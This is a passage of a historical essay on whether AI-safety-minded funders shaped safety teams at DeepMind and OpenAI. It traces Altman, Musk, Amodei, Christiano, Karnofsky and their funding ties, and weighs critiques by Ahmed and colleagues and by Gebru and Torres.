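In early 2015, some months before he proposed the laboratory to Musk, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He thought other disasters, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He had meant to write only about how to respond to the threat, and added the warning after showing drafts to a few people.

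The second post called for governments to regulate the technology. Altman was still pursuing regulation in June 2015, when he sent Musk his plan for the laboratory. He suggested waiting until the laboratory was running to release a public letter on regulation, and offered to leave Musk's name off it. Musk had evidently considered signing.

Altman may have emphasised safety because he knew it would appeal to Musk, who was already famous for fearing AI. The blog posts are evidence against this, since he published them before the first email about the laboratory. They don't rule out Musk's influence, because the two men knew each other and drew on the same sources. A commenter on the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* notes that both had read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, and that both met Bostrom in 2015.

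Brockman remembered a dinner in August 2015 at which he, Musk, Altman, Sutskever and a few others discussed the idea. Everyone had come with their own ideas, he wrote, but Musk and Altman had "a crisp vision of building safe AI". Both men were founders and future donors. If their vision persuaded Brockman to take safety seriously, then in his case the funders partly brought the concern about AI risk. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI must not be willing to destroy the world in a last-minute race to build AGI.

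### Amodei, Christiano and the people who knew them

The researchers who built OpenAI's safety team also had their own views on AI risk before OpenAI's donors paid them. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records Dario Amodei disagreeing with Tallinn, one of the funders. Tallinn compared work on AI risk to defusing a bomb. Amodei said there might be no bomb, or it might look so different from what people imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. He also found the terms "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened.

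Five years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei co-wrote, avoided most of that vagueness. It discussed cleaning robots and badly chosen scores, which an engineer can study without deciding whether a superintelligent machine is friendly. The paper reads like an answer to Amodei's 2011 objection. Tallinn may have helped to interest him in the subject, but Amodei didn't take his ideas about it from Tallinn.

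Christiano's early work came out of the circle around Yudkowsky. As a young computer scientist, he took part in a November 2012 workshop at what became MIRI, where participants studied systems that reason about themselves. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define its own truth without contradiction. The participants showed that a system can still assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities if it accepts a tiny amount of imprecision.

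In 2014 Christiano wrote essays on a more practical idea, an agent that takes whatever action its human overseer would approve of most, instead of pursuing a goal of its own. The experiments in which people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip followed naturally from this idea. Donors had supported some of his early work on AI safety through MIRI, which depended on donations. But they had not paid OpenAI to adopt his ideas, and he published the essays more than two years before Open Philanthropy's grant.

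Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) transcribes an October 2013 discussion between Karnofsky, Amodei, Yudkowsky and others, partly about MIRI's work. Karnofsky asked whether MIRI's mathematics was likely to affect how AI turned out, and whether it attracted the right people. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of going to a dangerous AGI project in 30 years and giving it results that would make it safe. If outsiders could not do that, a funder had a reason to want influence inside a laboratory, and in 2017 Karnofsky got a seat on OpenAI's board.

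The field was small enough for the same people to keep meeting. In August 2015, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million, and only a few other new organisations worked on the problem. Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute was five times the two institutes' combined annual spending. Altman thanked Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, and especially Amodei for reading drafts of his posts on machine intelligence. All three OpenAI connections therefore existed before OpenAI was founded. Thiel himself had helped to set up the Singularity Summit, where DeepMind's founders met people who could introduce them to him.

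Money and ideas influenced each other, so it is misleading to treat them as independent causes. Donors supported Yudkowsky's institute, Yudkowsky's essays persuaded Tallinn, and Tallinn bought shares in DeepMind, where Legg had reached similar conclusions, partly among the same people. Tallinn and Legg were both concerned about AI risk before Tallinn invested, but the essays that persuaded Tallinn also depended on funding, because Yudkowsky needed a salary while he wrote them.

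Any laboratory looking for safety researchers before about 2016 would have hired from the same small group, whoever funded it. DeepMind's hiring from the Future of Humanity Institute and from among the Future of Life Institute's founders is therefore weak evidence that funders chose the recruits.

Ideas could also reach a laboratory without funding attached. Six days after OpenAI's launch in 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* on Slate Star Codex. In it, he imagined a world that had invented a cheap nuclear device. To stop any one country from monopolising it, the authorities sent every household instructions for building one, and within a week both hemispheres had blown up. Alexander argued that spreading a technology widely does not make it safe if a single mistake is disastrous. He had no shares or board seat, but his essay moved Sutskever to argue for less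 openness.

### The investors of 2019

In March 2018 Zilis told Musk that Altman planned to let four or five large corporations invest in OpenAI, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. She said they seemed willing "just for access reasons", presumably meaning early access to OpenAI's technology. A month later Altman expected most of the first round to be "Reid money".

Hoffman led that round in March 2019 with Vinod Khosla of Khosla Ventures. Altman told Musk that month that OpenAI was already discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment with someone else. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. On this evidence, neither Khosla Ventures nor Microsoft was a safety-motivated funder. Hoffman's motive is less clear because he had attended a meeting of DeepMind's ethics board, but he has no recorded safety motive for this investment either.

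The draft announcement Altman sent Musk contained conditions meant to protect OpenAI's mission. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the new company, and only directors without a stake could vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. To avoid a race, OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors then got nothing. Altman assured Musk that the investors knew they "should never expect a profit".

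Here OpenAI was setting safety conditions for its funders, much as DeepMind's founders had in 2013 when they asked Google for an ethics board. Karnofsky was one of OpenAI's directors and may well have pressed for the conditions, so an earlier funder could have influenced them. But none of the new investors appears to have asked for them.

### Two changes of funding

Both laboratories changed funders, which provides a rough natural experiment. If safety-motivated funders had sustained the concern about AI risk, safety work should have weakened when others began to pay. Neither laboratory has published how many safety researchers it employed each year, so the comparison has to rely on known hires and papers.

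| Change | Safety work before | Safety work after | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, from private investors to Google, January 2014 | No known full-time staff or papers | At least four researchers by the end of 2016, and papers on off switches, test games and learning from human judgements | A far larger budget, the success of deep learning, Bostrom's book, competition from OpenAI |
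| OpenAI, from donors to Hoffman, Khosla Ventures and Microsoft, 2019 | A team from 2016, and papers on human preferences and debate | Safety still one of three main areas, and papers on language models and safe exploration | More computing power, Microsoft's commercial rights, a shift towards language models |

At DeepMind, safety work grew after the safety-motivated investors had gone. This is good evidence that the laboratory did not need them as shareholders to have a safety team, but poor evidence about what produced the team. A company with a hundred million pounds to spend on staff can afford specialists that a startup can't. *Superintelligence* came out about six months after the sale, and by 2016 many more computer scientists were willing to discuss AI risk. Any of these could explain the two-year gap between the sale and the first safety hires with known dates, and so could Legg's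 plan to leave most safety work until AGI was closer.

The change at OpenAI is a much less useful test. Hoffman was involved before and after it, since Brockman and Sutskever had named him as a donor when they announced the laboratory in 2015. Karnofsky stayed on the board, and Open Philanthropy's three-year grant had a year to run. The change wasn't sudden, either. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. The nonprofit ended that month with net assets of only $2.2 million, so he must have been counting on money that had not yet arrived.

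OpenAI's September 2019 paper on language models appeared two months after Microsoft agreed to invest, too soon for the investment to explain it. Later in 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a target without touching hazards. The course changes each time, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone report in their history of the field that standard learning methods usually failed to do the tasks both successfully and safely.

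The 2019 evidence shows at most that OpenAI's safety team survived its first months under investors. Within two years, Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. Their departure could be a delayed effect of the new funding, but OpenAI was selling a product by then, so having customers could equally have caused it.

Vicarious, another AGI startup, is a useful comparison. The forum post *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* mentions its $15 million Series A from Good Ventures, which later paid for Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, and Founders Fund, which had backed DeepMind. The post warned that the deal would encourage other investors to fund AGI projects without strong incentives for safety, and gave a scenario in which $450 million followed over ten years. Vicarious is not known to have built a safety team. That would count against the idea that such funders bring one with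 them, but the company published too little to be sure it had none. Good Ventures also may not have invested for safety reasons at that point.

### Other reasons to employ safety researchers

Expected sales, reputation and hiring could also explain the safety teams, without either worried funders or paying customers. A laboratory that expects to sell AI has a reason to make it reliable beforehand. In Tech Brew's *On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), Brockman said that GPT-3, released that year, was OpenAI's first general-purpose system with immediate commercial use, so anyone who invested in 2019 was paying for expected products. Reputation also mattered, which is why Brockman appealed to the moral high ground. It was especially useful for hiring, because OpenAI could not match its rivals' pay. By early 2016 one of its founding researchers had received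 a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, and a Google researcher it wanted was earning $165,000 plus $600,000 in shares. Brockman admitted in 2018 that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay. A safety team might persuade a worried researcher to accept less money. This probably helped OpenAI keep its team and may have encouraged DeepMind to hire, but it can't explain why Legg was giving talks about the danger in 2009, when he had no company to promote.

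### Histories that put ideas first, and critics who follow the money

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) treats the growth of the field mainly as a history of ideas, from speculation by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, through Yudkowsky and Bostrom, to experiments on real learning systems. In this account, Bostrom's book and the success of deep learning attracted talent and funding, and technology companies began to study safety too. Money was thus more a result of interest in the subject than a cause of it. The paper mentions Musk as someone who praised Bostrom's book, not as a donor.

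The histories of DeepMind and OpenAI partly support the account by Burden and colleagues. The first safety hires with known dates came after both developments, as they would expect. But Legg's warnings came five years before *Superintelligence*, so DeepMind's concern cannot have started with the book. Their account also leaves out how people earned a living while the ideas spread. Martin Rees, who co-edited the volume containing their account, had founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the philosopher Huw Price and Tallinn, a donor who influenced the field.

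In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk became one community that produces research and recruits its own members. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism is the view that the distant future matters enormously. The community grew through online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, supported by large amounts of donated money. Its members now work across industry, universities and policy organisations.

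The 2011 call, the 2013 conversation, Altman's draft readers and Open Philanthropy's reliance on advisers who worked for its grantee all fit that description closely. In such a community, funders and researchers may not form their opinions independently, even when both are sincere. Ahmed and colleagues' account fits OpenAI better than DeepMind, where the company that paid the safety researchers had no particular connection to effective altruism.

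Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a more hostile argument in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the roots of these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the race to build AGI grew out of the ideologies and that wealthy believers financed it. In their view, the promise of safe AGI helps make building AGI look respectable. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system for safety if its purpose is undefined, and would prefer researchers to build systems for specific tasks.

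At both laboratories, many of the people who feared AGI also wanted to build it, and the funders' money helped pay for more AI whatever their motives. Legg wanted to back several AGI teams. Altman concluded that nobody could stop AI and so proposed a laboratory, and Musk paid for one. Thiel, who was impatient for the Singularity, and Tallinn, who was afraid of it, both owned shares in DeepMind.

The records of DeepMind and OpenAI contradict any version of the argument in which rich donors introduced the concern about safety to laboratories that had none. Legg already had it, and Altman had published his own warning before OpenAI had any donors. The records can't settle the claim about eugenics, which concerns the history of the ideas, not who paid for them. The safety teams' early work partly met Gebru and Torres's point about testing, because it used defined tasks such as navigating a grid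 of squares or performing a simulated backflip. But the researchers' larger hope was that such results would carry over to AGI, a step Gebru and Torres reject.
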